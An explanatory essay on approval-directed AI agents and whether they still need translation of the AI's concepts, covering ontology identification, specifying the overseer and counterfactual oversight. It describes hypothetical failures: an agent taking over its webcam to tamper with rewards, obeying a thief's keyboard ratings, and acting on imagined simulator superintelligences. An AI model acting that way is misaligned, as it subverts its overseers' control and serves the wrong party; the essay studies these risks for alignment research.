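# Hypothetical and informed approval as a target for AI: does it still require translating the AI's concepts?

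## Approval-directed agents and the translation they were meant to avoid

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes the action it expects a particular person, its overseer, would rate highest. The overseer does not have to actually rate anything. The agent acts on hypothetical approval, which is the rating the overseer would give if asked, or on informed approval, which is the rating they would give if they also knew the relevant facts, usually those the AI knows. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to giving an AI a goal. One attraction was that nobody would have to translate human goals into the terms of the AI's own model of the world, which its designers may not understand and which may change as the AI learns. Researchers disagree about how much of this translation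 the design avoids.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the AI safety wiki Arbital, describes a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose an agent called Arthur handles Hugh's letters, and Hugh is invited to a cousin's wedding on the same weekend as a sales conference. A goal-directed Arthur takes the action it expects to lead to the outcomes its goal ranks highest. If the goal is Hugh's income, Arthur declines the invitation because it expects Hugh to earn more by going to the conference. A goal that included family would produce a better answer, but someone would have had to write it before the letter came. An approval-directed Arthur predicts how Hugh, after some thought, would rate each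 action it could take: accepting, declining, or leaving the letter on his desk. Most people in Hugh's position would probably prefer the last, and Arthur can predict this without anyone having told it how much a wedding matters.

Consequences still matter here, because Hugh will usually rate an action by what he expects to come of it, but they matter only through his judgement. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may be worse than the moves Arthur could have found alone. Christiano puts the limit at the lesser of the two parties' abilities. His answer is that Hugh's rating is imaginary, so the imagined Hugh can oversee many agents at once, spend longer on a decision than it could be worth, and have computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as which branch of the game to explore next. Most of the design's promise comes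 from these imaginary resources, but they also create most of the difficulty of saying exactly what the target is.

About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano reduced the proposal to a formula. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$V(a) = \text{how far the operator would judge } a \text{ to be a good action, upon reflection.}$$

The operator is the overseer under another name. Reflection is the further thinking and learning that the overseer does, in imagination, before giving a rating. Christiano compares this agent with one that maximises a utility function $U$, a function that assigns a number to every outcome. So $U$ applies to futures of the world, and $V$ applies to things the agent might do next.

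### The diamond maximiser

Either agent needs a world-model, the internal representation it uses to predict what will happen. The kinds of things and properties that a world-model uses to describe the world make up its ontology. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes the philosophical sense of "ontology", the study of what exists, from the computer science sense, in which an ontology belongs to a particular system and two systems can have different ones. People change ontologies too. In Pärnpuu's example, a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to loses her faith but finds she still wants to help them. She then has to work out again what that goal is based on.

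Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the standard example for a machine, Yudkowsky's agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition, which avoids arguments about human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Their AI's world-model stores each atom as a token, with the integer 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Their utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s, and it works well until the AI's experiments reveal that atoms have parts.

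The AI's behaviour then depends on which hypotheses it can consider. Yudkowsky describes an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible, classical atoms. No such universe straightforwardly explains the new data. The simplest one that fits contains an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it is far from obvious what it would do to the carbon in our own universe. Letting the agent consider other kinds of physics does not help by itself. Yudkowsky's companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, points out that a utility function that returns zero wherever it finds no 6s leads to the same behaviour, since the agent then cares only about the remote possibility that classical atoms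 exist after all.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would decide that carbon had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and would keep wanting diamonds. Getting a machine to do the same is the problem of ontology identification. It involves finding what human concepts refer to inside an AI's world-model, including after that model changes.

Yudkowsky separates two difficulties in it. In the first, *unknown substrate*, the programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, because physics may have another layer that nobody has discovered. In the second, *unknown representation*, they may have the physics exactly right and still be unable to find diamond in the AI's model. In the tutorial's example, the programmers show graphite and a diamond to the webcam and note which parts of the model respond, but the next day the AI adopts a more efficient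 encoding and they have to start again.

Problems with representation are likely to arise before problems with the substrate, though the latter are easier to explain. Yudkowsky expects an AI to find a better way of encoding diamonds well before it finds new physics. A realistic agent would also use several levels of description at once, thinking of wings when it designs an aircraft and of atoms when it does chemistry, and its utility function would have to identify diamond at every level. If the AI learned its ontology from data, the programmers may never have understood it.

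Finding the concept again can also involve a judgement about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Whether a carbon-14 atom counts towards the total depends on what the diamond-wanter cares about, and further physics won't settle it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, when the question means how much we ought to care about chimpanzees.

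### What a translation is

The first formal treatment predates the diamond example. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with a utility function $U$ defined on the states of an old ontology, $O_0$, that the programmers understood. The agent then adopts a better ontology, $O_1$. To keep using $U$, it needs a map $c$ from each state of $O_1$ to a state of $O_0$, or to a probability distribution over such states. This map translates states of the AI's world-model into states of the human's. The agent can then score a new state $s$ by the (expected) value of $U(c(s))$.

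De Blanc's method looks for maps in both directions between two models that let each predict, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts. In his toy problem, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that it has five. The best of ten searches matched the ends to the ends and divided the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. All the value stayed on the right-hand end, where most people would put it. This result is encouraging, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to a class of models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large models.

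More recent work is more hopeful that translation will work in practice than that it can be guaranteed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to neural networks that seem to contain many concepts people can recognise, and to different networks that arrive at similar internal representations. They then ask when a translation must exist. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything that connects $X_1$ with $X_2$, so once you know the variable, observing $X_1$ doesn't help you predict $X_2$, or vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell want to know under what condition Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

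For Alice to have her guarantee, anyone must be able to work out her variable from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone. One half of the proof is short. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice has her guarantee only if each of them determines hers. The model example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, one chunk gives you no further information about distant ones. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which matters because real cases are rarely exact. But many sets of observations have no such variable, and the theorem doesn't establish which human concepts qualify. A person's considered opinion of a plan that nobody has shown him looks like a much harder case than temperature.

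### Why approval looked like a way out

An older way to avoid translation is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs. An AI may replace its whole model of the world, but the set of signals its sensors can receive stays the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, maximises a reward signal and so never has to locate anything in its model of the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, if the diamond maximiser is rewarded for pictures of diamonds, it has a reason to take over its own webcam.

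Approval appeared to offer an alternative to goals about the outside world, which seem to need a translation, and goals about inputs, which seem to invite tampering. It is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers describe how to tell what is good instead of describing the good itself. They don't have to list valued things and then find the AI's concept for each one, because Hugh already has values and the agent only has to predict his verdicts.

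Christiano also thought the design would spare people some decisions they are in no position to make. The designers of a utility maximiser have to choose a decision theory (a rule for what counts as the best choice given one's beliefs), a format for values that can cope with infinite quantities and tiny probabilities, a prior (the beliefs the agent starts from), and an account of how the agent sits inside the world it is modelling. A goal-directed agent may never correct a mistake in any of these. An approval-directed agent can work with provisional versions, because if its decision theory recommends something plainly repugnant, $V$ will give that action a low score. This counts strongly in the design's favour, provided that Hugh would notice what was repugnant about the action.

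In Christiano's original essay, the designers also need not decide in advance how the agent should handle situations nobody foresaw, because the agent will do whatever they would most approve of when those situations arise. In the diamond story, Hugh would want diamonds and Arthur would discover nuclei. This wouldn't break a utility function, because Arthur has none that mentions carbon. Arthur would predict how Hugh would rate a plan to make diamonds out of carbon-14, and Hugh would presumably have a view once he had heard about neutrons. The judgement about Hugh's values is therefore left to Hugh. It is also a smaller judgement than a goal would require, because Christiano writes that Hugh might have to learn more than humanity yet knows to evaluate a whole future, whereas evaluating a single action is a far more modest task.

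None of this specifies which thing in Arthur's world-model is Hugh. Christiano hoped to avoid commitments about how an agent should reason, but what a word like "operator" refers to is a separate question. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he discusses what it would take to define $V$ and describes defining "the user" as closely related to several open problems on the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, including ontology identification. That agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, also includes operator modelling, the problem of how to represent a human operator as one part of a larger world so that the AI can read the operator's preferences off the model. Christiano would frame these problems differently, but he expected that someone would have to resolve the issue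 "on either approach", goal-directed or approval-directed.

That is a large concession, but it doesn't settle how much has to be translated. The builders of a goal-directed agent have to translate everything they want it to care about, while those of an approval-directed agent might need to translate only one person and a description of how that person thinks things over. Christiano had also raised the worry in the 2014 essay, where he asked whether examples could define an approval-directed agent or whether it would "already need a shared vocabulary" with its programmers. He was "cautiously optimistic" about examples. If people could instruct the AI in ordinary language, they would share all their concepts with it, and if they could use only mathematics, they would share just the most primitive ones. He expected real systems to fall somewhere in between, and hoped that approval-direction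 would still work if the borrowed concepts were somewhat imprecise. Yudkowsky has argued that the same problem returns when the AI has to find its programmers in a world of quantum fields, but Christiano disagrees.

### Three parts of the target

If a machine could answer any question in English, Christiano would ask it how Hugh would rate each possible action from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation, somebody asked him for a rating, and he had a few hours to think it over. The machine's command of English would handle all the translation. Without it, the designers have to define the parts of the question themselves. The formula for $V$ has two undefined terms, the operator and reflection, but the English version shows that reflection covers both somebody consulting Hugh and Hugh understanding the situation, which are quite different things.

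The overseer, Hugh, is the part that most resembles diamond. He is a physical object, and if carbon atoms are not basic in a theory of physics, he is not basic in it either. But he is only one object, and the AI may have a lot of evidence about him.

For most actions, nobody actually consults Hugh, so someone has to specify what would count as asking him and what else would be different if somebody had. If people do consult him now and then, his answer arrives as keystrokes, which the AI can recognise as inputs whatever model of physics it uses. That might remove the need for a translation here, but it would also bring back a signal worth tampering with.

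To give informed approval, Hugh would have to understand the relevant information. The AI holds that information in its own ontology, and Hugh has to understand it in his. Steven Byrnes (2026) faces this problem in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, which tries to revive the design (IDA is a training method that Christiano proposed for building such agents). In his version, the human as he is now judges the AI's plans, so a plan to brainwash him scores badly. But the plans exist only in terms of "the AI's inscrutable world-model", and a person might not be able to inspect even one of them. Informing Hugh could require translating anything the AI knows, whereas finding him only requires locating one thing.

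For each part, we therefore need to ask whether defining it requires a translation and, if so, whether the other parts require the same one. If all three required the same map $c$, then designers who could build an approval-directed agent could equally have written down a goal for a goal-directed one, and using approval would have saved them little of the work of translation. If the parts don't all require the same map, designers might be able to define some of them with a much smaller one, or with none.

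## Who the overseer is: picking out a person in the AI's model of the world

Arthur can't predict Hugh's ratings unless something in its design picks out Hugh. Yudkowsky has argued that this may take the same kind of translation as picking out diamond. His argument fills only a few lines of Arbital's page on ontology identification, and it concerns an AI that no longer knows how its goal applies after its world-model changes, not an approval-directed agent. Such an AI could ask its programmers, but its design would then have to define "programmer", and the problem may "reappear on the reflective level". In his example, the design defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the AI objects that "all I can find in this universe are quantum fields".

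Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent that doesn't know how its instructions apply to a new world-model has to defer to someone.
2. Something in the agent's design has to pick that person out.
3. Whatever picks the person out relies on a representation of the world, and that representation can change.
4. Nothing automatically connects the old description to the new representation.

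If all four hold, the agent can lose track of its programmers in the way the diamond maximiser lost track of diamonds. Arthur is more exposed to this than the agent Yudkowsky had in mind, because Arthur needs Hugh for every decision, while Yudkowsky's agent needs its programmers only when it is in doubt. Losing track of Hugh wouldn't necessarily make Arthur stop. An agent that could consider only Hughs made of indivisible atoms might keep acting on the ratings of such a Hugh, however unlikely he was to exist.

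### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in the comments on Arbital that indirect proposals define the agent's behaviour directly in terms of what it perceives, and never try to pick out the programmer in the AI's ontology. He expected formal accounts of language learning to start from perceptions too, and to work out how words correspond to a world that is unknown at first, without anyone attaching nouns by hand to the parts of a particular ontology. If he is right, the description of the overseer doesn't depend on anything that changes when the AI's model of physics changes.

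He also doubted that the AI would need special help to find its programmers again. It could relearn what a programmer is under a new physical theory the same way it first learned it. He thought it more likely that its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, and would help shape them. People seem to do this too, since they can learn quantum field theory and still believe that they had a mother.

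Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still thought this was a serious concern about how Yudkowsky had presented the problem, and he reported that Bostrom had independently given the same response. Christiano thought that because diamond is so easy to define, we are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. He believed everyone agreed that this would be a dead end for a real system. When he pressed people at MIRI, they fell back on a subtler justification, which he had not found written out anywhere. He acknowledged that getting an agent to care about things in the real world seems to be some kind of real problem.

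I think the reply handles the case of the programmer made of carbon atoms, but after the AI relearns a concept, its decision rule still has to find it. Suppose Arthur's decision rule takes its ratings from whatever the world-model has stored in a certain place, and the AI then adopts a more efficient encoding. The AI may still have an excellent concept of Hugh, stored in a different place, while the decision rule keeps reading from the old one. The designers therefore have to keep the procedure that first found Hugh and run it again after every change. Yudkowsky suggests something similar further down his page. He writes that if we understood the AI's representation well enough, we could write a program that finds the valued object from a description, and rerun it whenever the representation changes. He says such a program might plausibly find the AI's programmers, since they are the agents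 who caused its code to exist.

So the two views are closer than they appear in the exchange. Yudkowsky expects the search to work only if the AI states its hypotheses in a language that lets designers look up causes and categories, which ordinary programs don't. Christiano expects ordinary learning to be enough. In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, he treats the definition of "the user" as mainly a question about learning, above all how a system picks up a language or finds structure in unlabelled data. But learning can find Hugh again only if the evidence distinguishes him from everything else that might fit, which it sometimes doesn't.

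### Webcams, thieves and successors

The most literal way to define behaviour by perceptions is to define the overseer by the feedback channel, the physical input, such as a keyboard or data file, through which the agent receives ratings. Hugh's approval of an action is then the number that arrives through that channel, which Arthur can recognise whatever it believes about atoms.

Suppose Hugh gives his ratings by holding up cards in front of a webcam, and the laboratory replaces the webcam. If the design identifies Hugh with a pattern in the old camera's signal, Arthur has no overseer from then on. Yudkowsky anticipates this in his notes on Arbital. A definition in terms of sense data may run into what he calls Cartesian problems, which come from treating an agent as if it stood outside the world and only exchanged signals with it. A definition broad enough to allow for new webcams may bring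 back the problem of ontology identification. He advises designers to record a dependency in either case. Christiano's learner would probably still identify Hugh through the new webcam, especially if both cameras ran at the same time for a while, because one man holding up cards is the best explanation of both pictures. But that man is a thing in the world, so the definition now refers to something beyond the agent's inputs. The extension is small, and any capable AI would have a concept of him anyway.

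A stolen keyboard is a harder case. Christiano describes the danger in his original essay on Arbital, for a version of Arthur that learns what approval is from ratings in a file. Someone other than Hugh might enter ratings, and these could affect Arthur as soon as Arthur expected them to appear. Suppose a thief wants the code to Hugh's front door. Arthur predicts that next week the thief will sit at Hugh's keyboard and give top marks to the action of sending the thief the code. Arthur therefore sends the code today, which is how the thief gets to the keyboard. Christiano calls this kind of loop the most pathological case, and he thinks such exceptions are mostly obscure. Relearning doesn't help, because Arthur has already learned what the file will contain. We can call the thief's ratings fraudulent only if "Hugh" means the man himself rather than whoever is typing.

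To the agent, a change of overseer looks much the same as a thief taking over the keyboard. Christiano wants people to be able to replace a simple overseer with a more capable one, and counts it as an advantage that an approval-directed agent can change its own overseer if the present one approves. Suppose Hugh retires and his colleague Mary takes over his desk. An agent that defines its overseer as whoever uses the keyboard will obey Mary without any adjustment, but it would have obeyed the thief just as readily. The relevant difference is that Hugh agreed to the handover. Arthur could take this into account by treating the handover like any other action, and start acting on Mary's ratings if it predicts that Hugh would approve. Arthur would then have to find Mary in its world-model as well, but it could use whatever Hugh knows about her.

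### Distant simulators

One response to the thief problem is to define the overseer as the cause of the keystrokes during some period when everyone agrees that Hugh was typing. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, written largely by Yudkowsky, describes how this could go wrong. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) elsewhere in the universe, or in another one, runs a huge number of simulations of AIs like Arthur. Arthur can't tell whether it is one of them. Since there are far more simulated Arthurs than real ones, it concludes that it is probably simulated and that the most probable cause of the keystrokes it receives is the superintelligence. If its overseer is defined as the cause of the keystrokes, Arthur now acts on the superintelligence's approval.

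The simulator never has to make contact, because all the harm comes from Arthur's own beliefs about what such a being would do. According to the page, the attack should succeed by default under three conditions. First, the AI has to reason about the causes of its inputs using a method that treats the AI as part of the world. Second, it has to believe that distant superintelligences are likely to care about what happens in our part of the universe and to use a decision theory that accounts for how other minds predict their choices. Third, its goals have to depend in an exploitable way on its beliefs about its surroundings. The attack would be worthwhile for the simulator because simulating a young AI takes very few resources compared with what that AI might later control.

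Christiano, who had raised the problem in a security context, was less alarmed by it. In the comments on Arbital, he distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, the AI makes a few wrong predictions because it suspects it is in a simulation, and then real inputs prove it wrong. People can limit the damage as long as a few mistakes can't be catastrophic. He admits that this condition is very hard to meet, because every prediction system could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human stepped in. In the strong version, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and can make tens of thousands of mistakes before it changes its mind. Christiano considers this a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a simulator's interference a hundred times should notice the pattern.

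The page's other commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, asks whether this is a mistake. If the superintelligence runs a million copies, Arthur may be right to believe it is probably a copy, and a process that removes only false beliefs will keep that belief. Christiano answers that giving equal weight to every observer who might be you is itself the failure of learning, and that calling the resulting beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. Neither settles the matter, and I don't see how better evidence could, since a real Arthur and a simulated one would have the same evidence.

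To guard against the thief, designers want the overseer to be the person behind the keystrokes, but to guard against the simulator they want at least one check that depends on the keystrokes themselves. Yudkowsky recommends something like this, a signal that people can send directly, so that the AI's beliefs about who is sending it make no difference. A design could use both, with the person as overseer and a physical switch as a backstop. Arthur would still have to predict ratings that nobody has entered yet, which Christiano lists as an open concern in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital. If most copies of a system are simulated and receive different inputs from the real one, training it to predict the real inputs could be difficult.

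### Three ways of defining approval

How much the designers must specify about Hugh depends on what the machine already understands. The original essay on Arbital describes three kinds of hypothetical black box that would do the hard work of AI for the designers.

The most convenient box is the English-speaking machine described earlier, which can assign a probability to any sentence. The designers can refer to Hugh by name, and they can replace him with a more capable overseer by describing one. But the box's translation covers diamonds and justice as well as Hugh, so they could also have written an ordinary goal in English. Using approval would save them from deciding what the goal should be, but it wouldn't reduce the translation required. Today's language models come much closer to this box than anything that existed in 2014, though a system that can discuss Hugh fluently doesn't necessarily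 act on his approval.

Hugh is hardest to refer to when the box is what Christiano calls a "math intuition module", which can assign probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, for example that a certain algorithm returns $y$ when given $x$. The designers then have to do the translating themselves, in advance, by expressing Hugh and his deliberations as an algorithm. The resulting definition doesn't refer to the AI's ontology, so a change of ontology can't break it.

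The designers can give the third kind of box only labelled examples, $f(x) = y$ for some values of $x$, and the box predicts the rest. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series, its observations and the approval given to actions. At each step $T$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest expected value of $\text{approval}_T(a)$, then records its next observation. Hugh can enter a value for any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take. A clever enough Arthur works out that $\text{approval}_T(a)$ refers to whatever Hugh will later enter. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it when the stakes were high, but he later came to think that real systems, trained end to end, would resemble it most.

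Designers can give examples without translating any concepts or defining Hugh, but the learner still has to settle what the examples have in common. "What Hugh thinks of this action" and "what somebody will type into this file" agree on every example as long as Hugh does all the typing, but they differ once the thief types a rating. The designers could rule out that particular mistake by adding an example of a thief's rating, marked as one to ignore, but they would first have to notice the ambiguity and know what they meant by Hugh. We would need experiments to find out which interpretation a trained model adopts.

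Christiano expected real systems to fall somewhere in between, sharing some concepts with humans but not others. If so, designers could combine the three methods, for instance by giving the learner general facts about approval as well as sample ratings. Hugh seems a good candidate for a shared concept, because an AI that works with people has strong reason to tell them apart and plenty of data for doing so. Like Hugh's friends, it doesn't need a settled view of what a person ultimately is. The cases that remain difficult involve someone trying to impersonate him.

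### Turning a person into mathematics

Designers who share no concepts with the AI need another way to specify Hugh. They could record some of his behaviour and define him as the simplest program that reproduces it. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that this can fail in several ways.

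If the universe is deterministic and its laws are short, the shortest program that reproduces Hugh's behaviour may be a simulation of the whole universe, with instructions for where to look. Unlike a program for Hugh alone, it would have no input for new questions or output for his answers. Somebody would have to find Hugh inside the simulation and work out how to change what he hears, which is again the problem of ontology identification. Christiano also considered agents with far more computing power than the one doing the specifying. They could simulate the experiment that is supposed to define Hugh and interfere with its result, and do so on purpose if they guessed what the specification was for. Changing the measure of simplicity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

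Four months later he published a specification anyway, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012). As far as he knew, it was the first precise statement of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary he posted for other researchers, explains how the pieces fit together.

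The definition starts from data about a particular person's brain, such as neuroimaging records. A mathematically specified search through possible models finds one that explains the data, and this model is $H$. The search may be far too long for any real computer, because a definition only has to be exact. The definition also specifies $T$, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. $T$ is easier to define than $H$. Either the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal description of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory would do. The definition then lets $H$ type programs into $T$ and see what they return. $H$ might begin by building a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, and could go on to simulate whole worlds. Eventually the process outputs a number, $U$, and the AI acts to make $U$ as high as possible.

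An AI's actions can affect the output of a fixed calculation because $H$ is free to simulate the AI, see what it does, and choose the number accordingly. The AI doesn't run the calculation itself. It reasons about the likely result, much as a person can be confident that a wise friend would disapprove of torture without simulating the friend's brain. This calculation defines a goal, but in the Arbital essay Christiano says that similar definitions can also make approval-direction completely precise. The person in the calculation would rate an action instead of choosing a number for the world at large. Christiano was "pretty hesitant" about these definitions, but thought it promising to make any progress in such an extreme case.

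The definition refers only to a string of brain data, a search and a computer, so it contains no human concepts. To test how much this achieves, one reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse, and starting the definition with an exhaustive search for the original data. The new definition would be just as precise and pick out the same person, $H$, but an AI that had only the definition could no longer infer anything about what $H$ would want. The reader suspected that the original data would be nearly as useless to an AI with realistic computing power.

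Christiano responded that the AI doesn't have to rely on the definition alone. It can notice that people are good at predicting one another and borrow their methods, or it can ask them. The reader replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and wondered what it could ask, given that nobody knows how to formalise a word like "torture". I think Christiano has the stronger argument for a capable AI, but only because his answer reintroduces translation. To use what it learns from the people around it, the AI has to infer that the brain data in its goal came from one of them, since nobody writes that connection into the design. Further evidence may correct a wrong inference, because it is a bad prediction about a fixed target, whereas in the example of the programmer made of carbon atoms the target itself was wrong.

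The 2012 definition still assumes that the data are rich enough to pick out a person, that the search returns a brain with a place to connect the computer, and that it doesn't return a simulator imitating a brain.

### A question, an answer and whatever lies between them

Since 2022, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake has developed a proposal called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), which needs no brain data. The designers store a long, distinctive string of data on a computer as the question. A person then works for a fixed interval, perhaps some days, and stores a second string as the answer. This happens once, in reality, before the AI starts.

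The AI's goal refers to these two strings. It covers many hypotheses about the world, each a program, with more weight on simpler ones. Within each hypothesis, a formal search looks for the place where the question occurs and the later place where the answer occurs. A "place" here is a rule for reading a string out of the state of the world and for writing a different string in, again with more weight on simpler rules. The definition then replaces the original question with a new one, runs the hypothetical world forward, and reads off whatever string appears where the answer was. This gives a function from questions to answers. Since one answer can supply the next question, the person in effect gets as many intervals as the work requires, and can finally return a formal rule for scoring the AI's actions. Asking "how good is action $a$?" would turn the same construction into a definition of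 approval.

QACI defines the overseer, without describing them, as whatever lies between the two strings and turns one into the other. That might be Hugh, or Hugh with a library and some colleagues. This resembles a definition by feedback channel, but it refers to an interval in the past, so a thief who takes over the keyboard next week can't alter it. Yudkowsky's page on Arbital lists this as a goal: an agent should treat the identity of the things it cares about as a historical fact, not as something its future actions could change.

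However, the search has to find the right strings. The computer may have made backup copies of the question, and changing a backup would not affect what Hugh reads. An elaborate rule can also "find" the question in a cloud, because the rule can contain the string itself. The proposal therefore depends on simpler rules favouring the file that Hugh actually opened. It also depends on there being a definite fact about what would have happened if the file had been different. So QACI still needs a translation, in the sense of a rule that connects states of a modelled world to something its designers recognise. This translation is much smaller than the map $c$, since it only has to cover two strings of data.

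Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed picking out the user by causal role. In her PreDCA proposal (2022), the AI considers which computations the physical world is running under each of its hypotheses, and which of those computations behave like agents with goals. It then looks for agents that came before it and could have prevented it from running. This is a formal proposal similar to Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could find its programmers as the causes of its code. The method still works if a webcam is replaced or a keyboard is stolen, because neither changes who switched the AI on. But it requires a theory of when a physical system counts as running a given computation, which is a general translation from physics to programs, though not one that mentions any human concept. It also needs another test to distinguish Hugh from his employer, and from anyone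 simulating their world who could have declined to run the AI.

### Whether the simplest explanation is a simulator

The 2012 formalisation and QACI both use simplicity to choose among explanations, which exposes them to a more exact version of the simulator problem. The Solomonoff prior gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many of these programs will contain agents with preferences, that the agents will try to influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior, and that they will succeed.

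*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, that shows how they might. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest description of something. A program that produces our observations honestly needs our laws of physics $P$, our starting conditions $I$, and a pointer to our planet, $r$:

$$K(P) + K(I \mid P) + K(r \mid P, I).$$

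Suppose another universe has the same laws but different starting conditions $I'$, and a civilisation there simulates ours. A program that produces our observations from inside the simulation has length

$$K(P) + K(I' \mid P) + K(r' \mid P, I'),$$

where $r'$ points to the simulation. Nobody has to write the simulators into the program, because they evolve from $I'$ without further help. The two lengths could then be about equal, and if the civilisation runs a trillion simulations, together they outweigh the original. The simulators have another advantage. They would only bother to simulate places where somebody makes important decisions, whereas a pointer in the honest program also has to distinguish our planet from the inside of a star.

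The post, whose author had previously rejected the argument, accepts that it has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions that must hold for it to work. The simulators' universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and offer a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, and might have to coordinate with rivals who want the same thing. We must also be able to reason about them. The simulators' hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without intervention, although this could take many years. The author guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings who live inside programs can't literally use it, or simulate anyone who does.

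These objections make the attack look unlikely. That is reassuring for an AI that uses a practical approximation to the prior, but less reassuring for a definition, which nobody can correct once the AI is acting on it. Sharing more concepts with the AI might not help either, because Arthur could understand the words "the real Hugh" perfectly and still believe that the real Hugh was a simulator's puppet.

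### An overseer inside the agent

Byrnes's version of the design places the overseer in the agent's own thinking. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* compares this with a person, Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires someone who values honesty. Alex could fool his hero into thinking him honest, and might enjoy the praise, but when he considers the plan he imagines his hero being appalled by it, so he tends to drop it. The hero may be long dead, or a cartoon character, so Alex doesn't have to locate anyone in the world for his imagined hero to influence what he does.

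An AI built on this pattern would have no reference to lose when its model of physics changed, and neither a thief nor a new webcam would matter to it directly. Byrnes offers the pattern as a clue from human psychology and says he has no plan for building such a system. A commenter asked how anyone could ground the imagined approval, since nothing would correct it if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes raises a similar worry about what happens when a learned substitute for the overseer diverges from the real one. The real Hugh could correct the imagined approval, but the AI would have to know which of the people talking to it was Hugh.

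## What "if consulted" means: actual, sampled and imagined questions

Even if Arthur has identified the right Hugh and nobody else ever uses Hugh's keyboard, Arthur still has to predict what Hugh would say if asked, because nobody will ask him about most decisions. How much translation this hypothetical requires depends on which rating the designers mean.

Hugh's actual rating of a decision is the number he enters when somebody asks him to rate it, so decisions that never reach him have no actual rating. His sampled rating is the number he would enter if a random draw selected the decision for review. Most decisions are never selected, but the draw does take place, and Hugh reviews the decisions it selects. His imagined rating is the number he would enter in a consultation that nobody arranges. Christiano meant an imagined rating when he wrote of asking how Hugh would rate an action after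 a few hours' thought, since no one was going to give Hugh a few hours for each of Arthur's decisions.

### Drawing decisions at random

Christiano's procedure for obtaining sampled ratings is counterfactual oversight, in which the overseer rates a small random sample of decisions and the agent can't tell which ones. It works like this:

1. Arthur predicts, for each action it could take, the rating Hugh would enter if the draw selected this decision.
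2. Arthur chooses the action with the highest predicted rating.
3. A random number generator, which Arthur can't predict, determines whether the decision goes to Hugh.
4. If it does, Hugh looks at the circumstances, thinks for as long as he needs and enters his ratings.
5. The training process uses those ratings to improve Arthur's predictions, and continues for as long as Arthur is in use.

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests asking Hugh to review a decision only when a coin lands heads, which would happen once in 100,000 decisions. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and review only a few decisions a day. Hugh can answer long after Arthur has acted, so he can spend an hour on a choice that Arthur made in a second. A committee or even a whole electorate could take his place.

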